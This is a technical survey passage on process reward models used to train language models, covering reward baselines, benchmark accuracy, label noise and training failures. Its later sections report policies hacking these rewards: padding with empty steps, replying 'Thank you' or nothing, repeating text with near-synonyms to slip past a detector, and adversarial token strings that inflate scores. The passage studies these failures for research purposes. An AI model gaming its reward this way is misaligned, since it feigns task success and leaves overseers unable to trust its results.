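Suppose the other rollouts have four steps each and a lowest score of 0.2, so that each rollout's transformed rewards add up to about 0.2, or 0.05 per step. A four-step rollout with the same lowest score starts with an advantage of 0.2 − 4 × 0.05 = 0. It would start with −0.2 if it had eight steps and +0.15 if it had one. Under this baseline, policies learned to write everything as a single, very long step. If the average reward were negative, the bias would favour more steps instead.

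This baseline breaks the condition for leaving the average update unchanged. The total subtracted depends on how many steps remain, which the policy decides as it writes. Cheng and colleagues therefore subtract a single number from each token's return, calculated from the other rollouts alone:

$$A_{i,t}=R_{i,t}-\frac{1}{(G-1)N}\sum_{m\ne i}\sum_{l}R_{m,l}$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the return at token $t$ of rollout $i$, $G$ is the group size and $N$ is the maximum length of a rollout. Splitting a rollout into more steps no longer changes the baseline the program subtracts. However, when rollouts are short, the baseline is too small to remove much noise. With the paper's limit of 8,192 tokens and rollouts of 500 tokens, it is about one-sixteenth of the average return.

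### Adding the outcome

Most methods keep a reward for the final answer alongside the step scores, and the step scores must not outweigh it. Gao and colleagues give the reward for a right answer a weight of 5 and the step rewards a weight of 1. This weighting isn't enough with raw scores, because six filler lines scored 0.9 each add up to 5.4. Nor is it enough with Clip, which penalises a step scored 0.2 by 0.6, so nine such steps cancel the reward for a right answer. Delta adds at most 1 to any step's return, and min-form keeps the return within the range of a single score, so with either method a fixed weight can keep the final-answer reward larger than the contribution from the step scores.

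GRPO implementations can add the outcome and process rewards before or after normalising them. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) adds them before. When all rollouts in a group have the same outcome, the outcome reward then cancels out and the process scores alone determine the advantages. The paper presents this as a useful signal from groups that would otherwise provide none. The same mechanism caused the collapse in Wang's runs, so its value depends on whether the process scores should have that much influence.

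When outcomes differ, adding the rewards before normalising them can leave the process scores with little influence. As *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains, the reward with the largest scale then dominates the shared standard deviation. If two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, their sum may vary so little that dividing by its standard deviation amplifies noise. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalises again over the whole batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Cheng and colleagues' GRPO version of PURE also normalises the outcome and process returns separately. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits a tool call with the change in the answer's correctness from before the call to after it, and combines two separately normalised advantages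 with adjustable weights.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, restrict the process part to right answers. A language model rates the reasoning of each right answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program compares these ratings only with one another:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(\mathbf r)}{\text{std}(\mathbf r)}+\frac{q_i-\text{mean}_C(\mathbf q)}{\text{std}_C(\mathbf q)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the outcome reward, $q_i$ the rating and $C$ the set of right answers. The second term is zero for wrong answers, and for a right answer if it is the only one in its group. A high rating therefore adds no credit to a wrong answer, and a careful derivation gets more credit than a lucky guess. But each rollout has only one rating, so this rule doesn't locate mistakes within it, and the correct lines in a failed answer get the same penalty as before.

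Separate normalisation puts the two parts on the same scale, but the process part can still outweigh the outcome part. Suppose six of eight rollouts are right, five with a rating of 1 and one with 0.5. The outcome part gives each right answer +0.58, but the process part gives the lower-rated one −2.24. Its total of −1.66 is almost as bad as the −1.73 for a wrong answer, although its reasoning had only minor faults. Multiplying the process part by a quarter would raise that answer's advantage to +0.02.

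## How reliably do process reward models find wrong steps?

Every rule for turning step scores into advantages passes on the PRM's mistakes. If a PRM gave the line "50 + 33 = 83" a score of 0.9, no rule could direct the penalty to it. Researchers measure how often PRMs make such mistakes by testing them on finished solutions with known errors. These tests are easier for a PRM than training is, because no policy has learned to write text that the PRM overrates.

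### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that later PRM papers commonly report. It has 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems: 400 from GSM8K, 1,000 from MATH, and 1,000 each from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which are collections of competition and Olympiad problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The model under test must either give the position of the first wrong step or report that every step is right. The benchmark does not score later steps because it is debatable whether they count as correct. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but not lead to the correct answer.

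Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors and could consult a reference solution. Three annotators judged each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution if fewer than three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of solutions overall. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the hardest cases to judge, which probably makes PRMs look somewhat better than they are. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had agreed on only 48%.

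The score, called F1, combines two accuracies:

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and $b$ is the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is low if either is low. One PRM accepted 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones, so its F1 was 7.7.

That PRM comes from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study by the same team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The team also released two PRMs, which appear in the last two rows below. The other rows are from December 2024.

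| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview as judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini as judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
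| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The early PRMs did worse than general models simply asked to criticise the solution. The general models could work through a step before judging it, and o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length, did best. The 2025 Qwen PRMs closed much of the gap, but the larger one still found the exact error in only 65% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and wrongly faulted 21% of the sound ones.

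Progress among PRMs has been slower since then. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest overall in its comparison, although the paper's own method did better on MATH. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports gains of 8 to 14 points over a prompted judge without human labels, and its method improved error detection most on the hardest problems. The table's scores for judges are out of date. General models have become much better at mathematics since o1-mini, so a current one would probably score higher.

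### Other kinds of fault

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests for faults that a search for the first false statement can miss. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include faults such as contradictions between steps, missing conditions, circular arguments and redundant steps. Besides eight categories for faults, a ninth contains only correct solutions, several to a problem. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. A typical case has 13 steps, about two of them faulty. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted more than 92% of the alterations as valid.

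The PRMBench score combines an F1 for right steps with an F1 for wrong ones, and random labelling scores 50. People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, scored 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only a sample of 394 cases. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2, and the Math-Shepherd PRM scored 47.0, worse than chance.

Several PRMs marked nearly every step as correct. ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of right steps correctly but only 21.2% of wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 82.9% for right steps and 58.2% for wrong ones.

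Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 50.4 on redundant steps, no better than chance, and 73.7 on plainly false statements. A PRM trained to judge correctness should arguably accept a redundant step, since the step is true. But that means it can't penalise useless remarks in successful rollouts, such as the remark that 100 is a perfect square.

### What a flag is worth

Both benchmarks contain more errors than a good policy would make. About two-thirds of ProcessBench solutions and about one in six PRMBench steps have errors. When errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the steps a PRM flags as wrong.

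Suppose a PRM catches 80% of wrong steps and flags only 5% of right ones, and that 1 step in 20 is wrong. Correct flags then make up 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040 of all steps, and false alarms make up 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The PRM is right in only 46% of its flags. The same PRM does better or worse as the error rate changes:

| Steps that are wrong | Wrong and flagged | Right but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
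|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 80% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.040 | 0.0475 | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.008 | 0.0495 | 14% |

A policy that improves during training moves down this table, so its PRM's flags become less trustworthy even if the PRM hasn't changed. The PRM in the example is better than the ones Song and colleagues tested. With ReasonEval-7B's accuracies and 1 wrong step in 20, only about 20% of flags would be correct. GPT-4o catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, so only 15% of its flags would be correct.

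The flags in the middle row are still informative. A flagged step is wrong 46% of the time and an unflagged one about 1% of the time, compared with 5% for steps in general. A training rule that uses the scores as probabilities can benefit from this, but a rule that penalises every flagged step would penalise more correct steps than wrong ones. False alarms are a further problem for rules based on the lowest score in a rollout, because a correct 20-step solution has a 64% chance of containing at least one if false alarms are independent.

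### Why Monte Carlo labels are noisy

Much of the difference between PRMs comes from their labels. Math-Shepherd's hard labels count a step as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. A wrong step can therefore be labelled correct if the completer, the model that writes the continuations, fixes the mistake or cancels it out by chance. The labels can also mark a correct step as wrong when the rest of the problem is hard and all eight continuations fail. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, all eight fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%.

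More continuations make the second mistake rarer and the first more common. This helps explain why *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that Monte Carlo labels matched human ones poorly, regardless of how many samples were used or how strong the completer was. The share of eight continuations that succeed is a rough estimate even of a prefix's value, with a standard error of up to 0.18.

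Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. They tested the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions, where the figure is the average accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
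| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by Qwen2.5-72B | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The middle two rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on the judge's labels (74 against 61), but on OlympiadBench its F1 was much lower (19 against 39). It also passed only 54% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, while the other PRM passed 95%. We would expect this if the completer had often failed after correct steps in hard problems. The PRM trained on human labels scored highest with the least data, but it was also trained on different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

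A simple remedy is to keep only the data on which two sources of labels agree. The Qwen team discarded every solution where the continuations and the judge disagreed on the location of the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The released Qwen PRMs were trained on data filtered this way. *Athena* (2025) instead keeps the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree.

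### What choosing the best answer hides

The two score columns in the last table rank the PRMs in nearly opposite orders. The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors but did worse than two of the others at choosing answers. None of the four chose answers better than a majority vote, which scored 66.2.

A best-of-N test, in which a PRM chooses the best of many answers, checks only whether the chosen answer is right, and a right answer can have faulty working behind it. Zheng and colleagues' annotators for *ProcessBench* found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers that they examined on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A PRM can therefore lose points on this test for correctly marking such solutions down, but not for missing the error.

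Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs only on solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. They average the results over the four problem sets, which gives 7 GSM8K solutions as much weight as 259 from Omni-MATH. If all 521 solutions count equally, the Math-Shepherd PRM found the error in 14% of them, the PRM trained on PRM800K in 33%, and the released Qwen PRMs in 56% and 66%. GRPO with a verifiable reward gives full credit to every step of these solutions, including the wrong ones. A PRM could therefore help here, but most early PRMs would usually have missed the error.

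Some PRMs also behaved much like outcome reward models. In four of those tested, including Math-Shepherd's, the last step received the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, and a low score there dominates both the product and the minimum of the step scores. Such a PRM can choose answers well, but in training it would add little to a check of the final answer.

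Song and colleagues found the same disconnect with seven PRMs. The PRMs' best-of-8 averages ranged only from 72.7 to 75.1, while their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, and the two rankings were essentially unrelated. Seven models are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the Math-Shepherd PRM, which had the lowest PRMBench score, did slightly better at best-of-8 selection than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the highest. The best-of-N results that made PRMs popular are therefore weak evidence of how well they would assign credit to steps.

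### Errors in human labels

People make labelling mistakes too. *DeepSeekMath* says that about 20% of PRM800K's annotations are wrong, citing a comment in the dataset's public issue tracker. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* lists the discussion as a user's question about the correctness of the step ratings, now closed, with three comments. *DeepSeekMath* doesn't say how many labels anyone rechecked or how they were chosen.

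It also doesn't specify whether the 20% refers to steps or to solutions. PRM800K has about eleven labelled steps per solution, so if a fifth of the solutions each had one wrong label, only about 2% of all step labels would be wrong. The 20% figure is only an informal estimate that a well-known paper repeated.

PRM800K's quality control makes a substantial error rate plausible but doesn't confirm the 20% figure. Lightman and colleagues admitted annotators who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. This was the minimum for each person, so the average may have been much higher. They kept testing annotators during the work and removed those whose quality slipped too far. Uesato and colleagues also report a figure of about 20%, but it is the share of their own, separate data that they removed during cleaning.

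Whatever the true rate of labelling mistakes in PRM800K, training on it produced the best error-finder in the Qwen team's comparison of labels. Those mistakes can also affect test results, because PRMBench starts from solutions that PRM800K marks as fully correct. If an annotator missed an error in one of these solutions, a PRM that finds it loses points.

### Harder problems and other subjects

ProcessBench scores fall as problems get harder, but more for some PRMs than others. The Skywork PRM dropped from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Part of this drop may come from its cut-off between right and wrong steps, which Zheng and colleagues chose to maximise its GSM8K score. The PRM trained on PRM800K, whose human labels cover only MATH problems, still scored 50.7 on OlympiadBench. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo labels transfer badly because they depend on the model that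 wrote the continuations. One model may always recover from a wrong step that leads another to a wrong answer.

All the ProcessBench solutions come from open models of 2024, and stronger models may make subtler mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025) instead uses leading models' answers to open-ended questions from recent Olympiads. It also grades more strictly, counting as wrong any step that builds on an earlier mistake.

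There is less evidence outside text-only mathematics. VisualProcessBench has 26,950 human step labels for problems that combine text and images. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), the best PRM tested on this benchmark reached an F1 of 62.2, only 2.4 points more than a standard PRM. This F1 is calculated over individual steps, so it can't be compared directly with the ProcessBench scores.

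In other tasks, people and models may not agree on what a wrong step is. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a set of 987 cases in which a model uses software tools, counts a step as wrong if, for example, the model picks the wrong tool or skips a required stage, even if the step contains no false statement. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for question answering with a search engine, using labels from QwQ-32B. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled a sample under the same instructions, the two models agreed closely on final answers, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.52 for search steps and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The labels for reasoning steps depended on whether the reasoning supplied new and useful information, which is a matter of opinion. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, so the 0.12 figure is imprecise, but they are the steps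 for which a PRM's judgement would be most useful.

### Mistakes that a rollout later corrects

Long reasoning creates a different difficulty, because the policy may correct its own mistakes. In the five-line solution to the counting problem, the policy first counted 34 multiples of 3 and then corrected this to 33. ProcessBench would record only the error. PRM800K's annotators would have stopped labelling at that error, and the Qwen team likewise removed every step after the first wrong one from its training data, so PRMs trained on such data get no labelled corrections. Uesato and colleagues' rule marks the correction itself as wrong, so a PRM that learned the rule perfectly would train the policy not to fix its mistakes.

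*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labelling steps that follow an error as wrong if they build on it, and right if they correct it or start a new approach without errors. Under these rules, the line that restores 33 and the final line that reaches 67 would both be labelled right.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains why the older labels fail here. Its own method assumes that a solution is correct only if every step is correct, which holds if later steps can only add to earlier ones. If a later step can withdraw a mistaken claim, the finished argument may be sound even though the text still contains the mistake. As a possible extension, which it does not test, the paper suggests treating reasoning as a graph of claims that later steps can add, change or delete, and judging the current graph instead of the full text.

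How much this matters depends on how often models correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that after reasoning models reach a first candidate answer, they mostly confirm it rather than change it. Labels that stop at the first error would lose little in such cases. But the study counts everything before the first candidate answer as forward reasoning, so its finding doesn't cover corrections made before that answer, like the one from 34 to 33.

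The main benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, use much shorter solutions than a reasoning model's rollouts, which may have hundreds of steps. The average solution has five to nine steps in ProcessBench, depending on the subset, and about 13 in PRMBench. A good score on either is therefore weak evidence that a PRM can judge the steps of a rollout in which the policy abandons one approach, tries another and returns to the first.

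### Scoring without the question

A step can be sound in itself and still answer the wrong question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether three PRMs and one outcome reward model detect this. The tests altered the models' input by deleting the question, replacing it with one from a different problem, changing its numbers or removing half of the solution.

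Deleting the question changed the scores least, and changing the numbers in it generally changed them most. When the smallest PRM chose among 16 solutions by a Qwen model without seeing the question, average accuracy over four benchmarks fell only from 66.5% to 66.1%. A mismatched question lowered accuracy more. When a PRM based on Llama chose among eight solutions by a weaker model, accuracy was 33.0% with the right question, 31.1% with none and 23.2% with the wrong one, which is below the 24.8% that the weaker model scored with a single attempt. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is consistent and don't establish whether the reasoning follows from the problem.

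The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The candidate solutions all answered the same question and often restated its contents, so a competent judge could rank many of them without seeing the question. The losses from deleting the question were small, but so were the gains from using a PRM at all. The Llama-based PRM gained 8.2 points over a single attempt, and deleting the question removed 1.9 of those points, nearly a quarter. Supplying a mismatched question also hurt performance, which shows that the models do use the question when they have one.

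Xu and colleagues also took each PRM's score from the last step alone, so their results concern whole solutions and don't show whether a PRM would detect a step that doesn't follow from the one before it. They do suggest that PRMs may easily miss one type of error. If a rollout treated "divisible by 2 or 3" as "divisible by 2 and 3", it would correctly count 16 multiples of 6, and the lines after that mistake would all be consistent with one another. A PRM that relied mainly on consistency could give them all high scores, although a check of the final answer would reject the rollout.

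## What happens when a model is trained to raise a process reward model's score?

A policy trained to raise a PRM's score learns to produce the steps that the PRM overrates, so the PRM's mistakes can become more common than they were on a benchmark. If a PRM gives an empty remark a score of 0.9, rollouts that contain the remark receive too much reward, and the update makes the remark more likely. A mistake that affects one solution in a thousand at first can eventually affect nearly all of them.

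### Padding with empty steps

Gao and colleagues developed the Clip and Delta rules after running into this problem in 2024. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The PRM was the same size as the policy and was trained on Math-Shepherd-style hard labels.

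The policy's answers soon grew longer, with more and more steps. In one rollout, the task was to find the tenth term of a number sequence. The policy began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored above 0.95 although they contain no mathematics. Much later, the policy wrote steps that were just a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave these only 0.12 to 0.20, but even a low positive score adds to the total. The rollout earned 146 altogether. Since a step can earn at most 1 and a correct answer earns 5, the rollout must have had more than 140 steps.

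These are the policy's scores on the MATH test set, in per cent. For the first column of results, the policy chose the most likely token at every position. For the second, it sampled tokens as usual.

| Reward in training | Most likely tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Final answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Final answer and raw PRM scores, after 1 pass through the data | 11.2 | 14.7 |
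| Final answer and normalised PRM scores, after 2 passes | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Final answer and normalised PRM scores, after 5 passes | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Final answer and Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Training on raw PRM scores made the policy less accurate. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline, and accuracy fell sharply from the third pass.

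Clip and Delta, which had kept returns bounded on artificially padded solutions, also repaired the damage in training. Together, however, they beat the final-answer reward by only 0.9 points, which is 43 of the test set's 5,000 problems and less than one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, the step rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the model always chose the most likely token. When tokens were sampled, accuracy rose for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

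### Summed scores against the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues trained a better scorer, a 7-billion-parameter PRM, on the human labels of PRM800K. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, slightly above the best PRM in that benchmark's original comparison. They used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Some runs used PRM scores alone, and others added a check of the final answer for a random tenth of the problems.

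When the program summed the step scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at the 25th update. By the 80th update, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Checking a tenth of the answers did not prevent the collapse.

Min-form, which bases the return on the lowest step score, lasted much longer. With PRM scores alone, training went well until about update 270. Then the PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers, which the researchers recorded but did not use, fell sharply. With answer checks for a tenth of the problems, min-form training remained stable even at twice the learning rate.

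The policies learned several ways to raise their reward without solving problems, one of which was to plan without calculating. A rollout from training shows how summed scores encouraged this. Its first three lines set out an approach, and its last six carried it out with mistakes. The planning lines had returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. All six solution lines had negative returns. The PRM had scored two of them 0.90 and 0.70, but their returns also included the penalties for later mistakes. The update therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely. Later, a policy asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms wrote seven headed steps of advice about identities and never worked out the value, which is 12.

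Under the baseline that depended on the number of steps, the policy also raised its score by writing everything as one long step. The program started a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one such rollout, the policy had to find the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It made an early mistake and got √545 instead of 30, but the PRM could give the whole solution only one score.

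The min-form runs ended because the policy learned to hack the PRM by writing almost nothing. It answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty reply, and the PRM gave these high scores. Cheng and colleagues observed this in all their runs that relied on PRM scores alone, and consider it inevitable with PRMs of this design.

### Repetition that passed the answer check

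Training could also collapse when the reward included answer checks. Cheng and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B with min-form scores at double weight, plus the usual answer checks on a tenth of the problems. During the first 360 updates, some wrong answers were long and repetitive, but this did no harm because they received little reward. At update 361, some answers with the correct result also became highly repetitive and reached the length limit. They still received full reward from the check, and accuracy collapsed within five updates.

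The researchers tried giving repetitive answers no reward, even if the result was right. Their detector looked for long stretches of identical text. The policy then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the detector missed, and training collapsed anyway. The PRM might have caught such text if its training data had contained anything like it.

### Checking the headline result

Cheng and colleagues report that their best policy, trained with min-form scores and checks for a tenth of the answers, averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks. The same model trained with answer checks on every problem averaged 48.3%. Most of the difference comes from one small test:

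| Benchmark | Answer checks only | PRM scores and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Minerva Math | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.8 | 44.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Average of all five | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Average without AMC 2023 | 45.3 | 46.0 |

A difference of nine correct answers on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points. The scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which leaves more room for luck. On the other two base models, the combined reward led by about 3.5 points even without AMC 2023, so the method may well help, but by less than the figure of 53.3 suggests.

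The combined reward is not always stable. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reran the published code with several random seeds and a different PRM, also trained on PRM800K labels. With PRM scores alone, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy was exploiting the PRM in fewer than 50 updates, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one after several hundred. Checking a tenth of the answers didn't reliably prevent this. For at least two of the three policies, at least one run went wrong before training ended.

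The paper's own PRM, which learned without labels, was harder to exploit. Both mathematics policies completed training on its scores alone with no sign of hacking, although the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually learned to exploit it. This PRM and the labelled one had the same architecture and training solutions, so the difference must come from the labels or the way of learning from them, but the paper doesn't establish the exact reason. It also notes that the more robust PRM may be worse at locating errors than leading supervised ones, so a high ProcessBench score doesn't guarantee that a PRM will resist exploitation during training.

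### High scores for wrong answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, set out to find weaknesses deliberately. They studied two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the strongest PRMs on ProcessBench. They began by altering ProcessBench solutions or their questions and measuring how the score changed. These are the average changes for the two larger PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

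| Alteration | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs rightly ignored rewording. Unfounded assumptions, such as a sudden claim that two unknown numbers are both greater than 20, barely changed the Skywork PRM's scores, while the Qwen PRM usually penalised them heavily. The paper concludes that PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning, but the Qwen PRM's results in the second and third rows count against such a general claim.

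The results for replaced questions are hard to use because the paper's text and its table of averages contradict each other. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly misses it. In the table, the Qwen PRM has the larger drop.

Tiwari and colleagues next used the PRMs' gradients to search for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised each string on eight solutions and tested it on eight solutions to other problems. With 100 added tokens, the small Skywork PRM's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM's rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's fell from 0.29 to 0.25. So only the smallest of the three was seriously vulnerable to this attack. A policy in training can still find ordinary text that the PRM overrates, even though it has no access to the PRM's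 gradients.

In their last experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using PRM scores as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

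To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the researchers took rollouts on problems from the 2025 AIME and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the trained one's rollouts after rewording. The loss from rewording as a share of the total gain is

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}=43\%$$

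Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02, so most of the 0.169 probably reflects a style that the policy learned. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content. But accuracy stayed near zero, so the policy may have learned to write more elaborate arguments that were still wrong.

This experiment is a severe test of PRMs as a training goal, but it provides little evidence about their use for credit assignment. The policy could barely solve any AIME problems initially, so accuracy had almost no room to fall and there were few correct rollouts to reinforce. The reward did not check the answer. The program also reduced the step scores to one number per rollout, the last score for Skywork and the lowest for Qwen, and GRPO then gave every token in a rollout the same advantage. The PRM therefore replaced the outcome reward without making credit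 assignment any finer.

### Why training finds these weaknesses

Adding up the scores causes the padding even if the PRM judges every filler line correctly, so a better PRM would not solve the problem. Changing the rule that turns scores into rewards can solve it. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the Delta rule prevented the collapse with the same PRM.

Rewards for saying nothing have a different cause. A PRM scores each step from only the question and the text so far. "Let's count the multiples" is a good opening line, but it is worthless as a whole rollout. Suppose the PRM gives 0.9 to every sound line in the counting problem and 0.2 to a wrong one, and the policy solves the problem a quarter of the time. Under min-form, a full attempt scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375 on average, while a rollout that stops after the opening line scores 0.9. Even a perfect judge of correctness would create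 this incentive, because every additional line is another chance to make a mistake.

Agents, models that work through a series of tool calls, can show the same blindness in the opposite direction, by working too long. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to edit film trailers. For each turn, they added a process term to the rollout's usual advantage:

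$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{out}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ comes from the finished edit, and $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares the score for turn $t$ with the scores at the same turn in the group's other rollouts. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. The language model Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the turns, and each score was an average of three judgements. Because a turn's advantage included no scores from later turns, the policy couldn't gain by padding in the way Gao and colleagues describe.

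At first the process scores encouraged useful habits, such as looking at more of the footage. After about 30 updates, process rewards kept rising while outcome rewards fell. The resulting policy made 166 tool calls per rollout, compared with 52 for a policy trained on outcomes alone, and 44.1% of its rollouts ran out of budget, compared with 0.3%. Its average score was 0.334, compared with 0.413 for the outcome-only policy. Each extra inspection could look sensible on its own, but the score for a turn did not reflect the risk that the agent might never deliver an edit.

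The remaining cause is that the PRM stays the same while the policy changes. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) shows this with a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts. As policy training continued, the process reward on validation data kept rising, but the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper's two explanations are that the policy moved too far from the rollouts the PRM was trained on, and that there were too few of those rollouts for the PRM to generalise well. The repetitive answers that Cheng and colleagues observed are an extreme example of the first, since PRM800K contains hardly any solutions like them.

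### Checking final answers

Bounded rules such as Delta and min-form deal with padding, but a policy can still exploit individual scores. Checking the final answer is the most direct protection against empty or unfinished rollouts. How well this works depends on the weight given to the check and on how often the policy succeeds.

Suppose a correct answer in the counting example earns an additional reward $w$. A genuine attempt then earns $0.375+0.25w$ on average, so it outscores the empty opening line only if $w$ exceeds 2.1. On a problem the policy solves one time in twenty, a genuine attempt earns 0.235 from the PRM, and $w$ would have to exceed 13.3. The check therefore protects least on the hardest problems, where outcome rewards are rare and step scores would be most useful.

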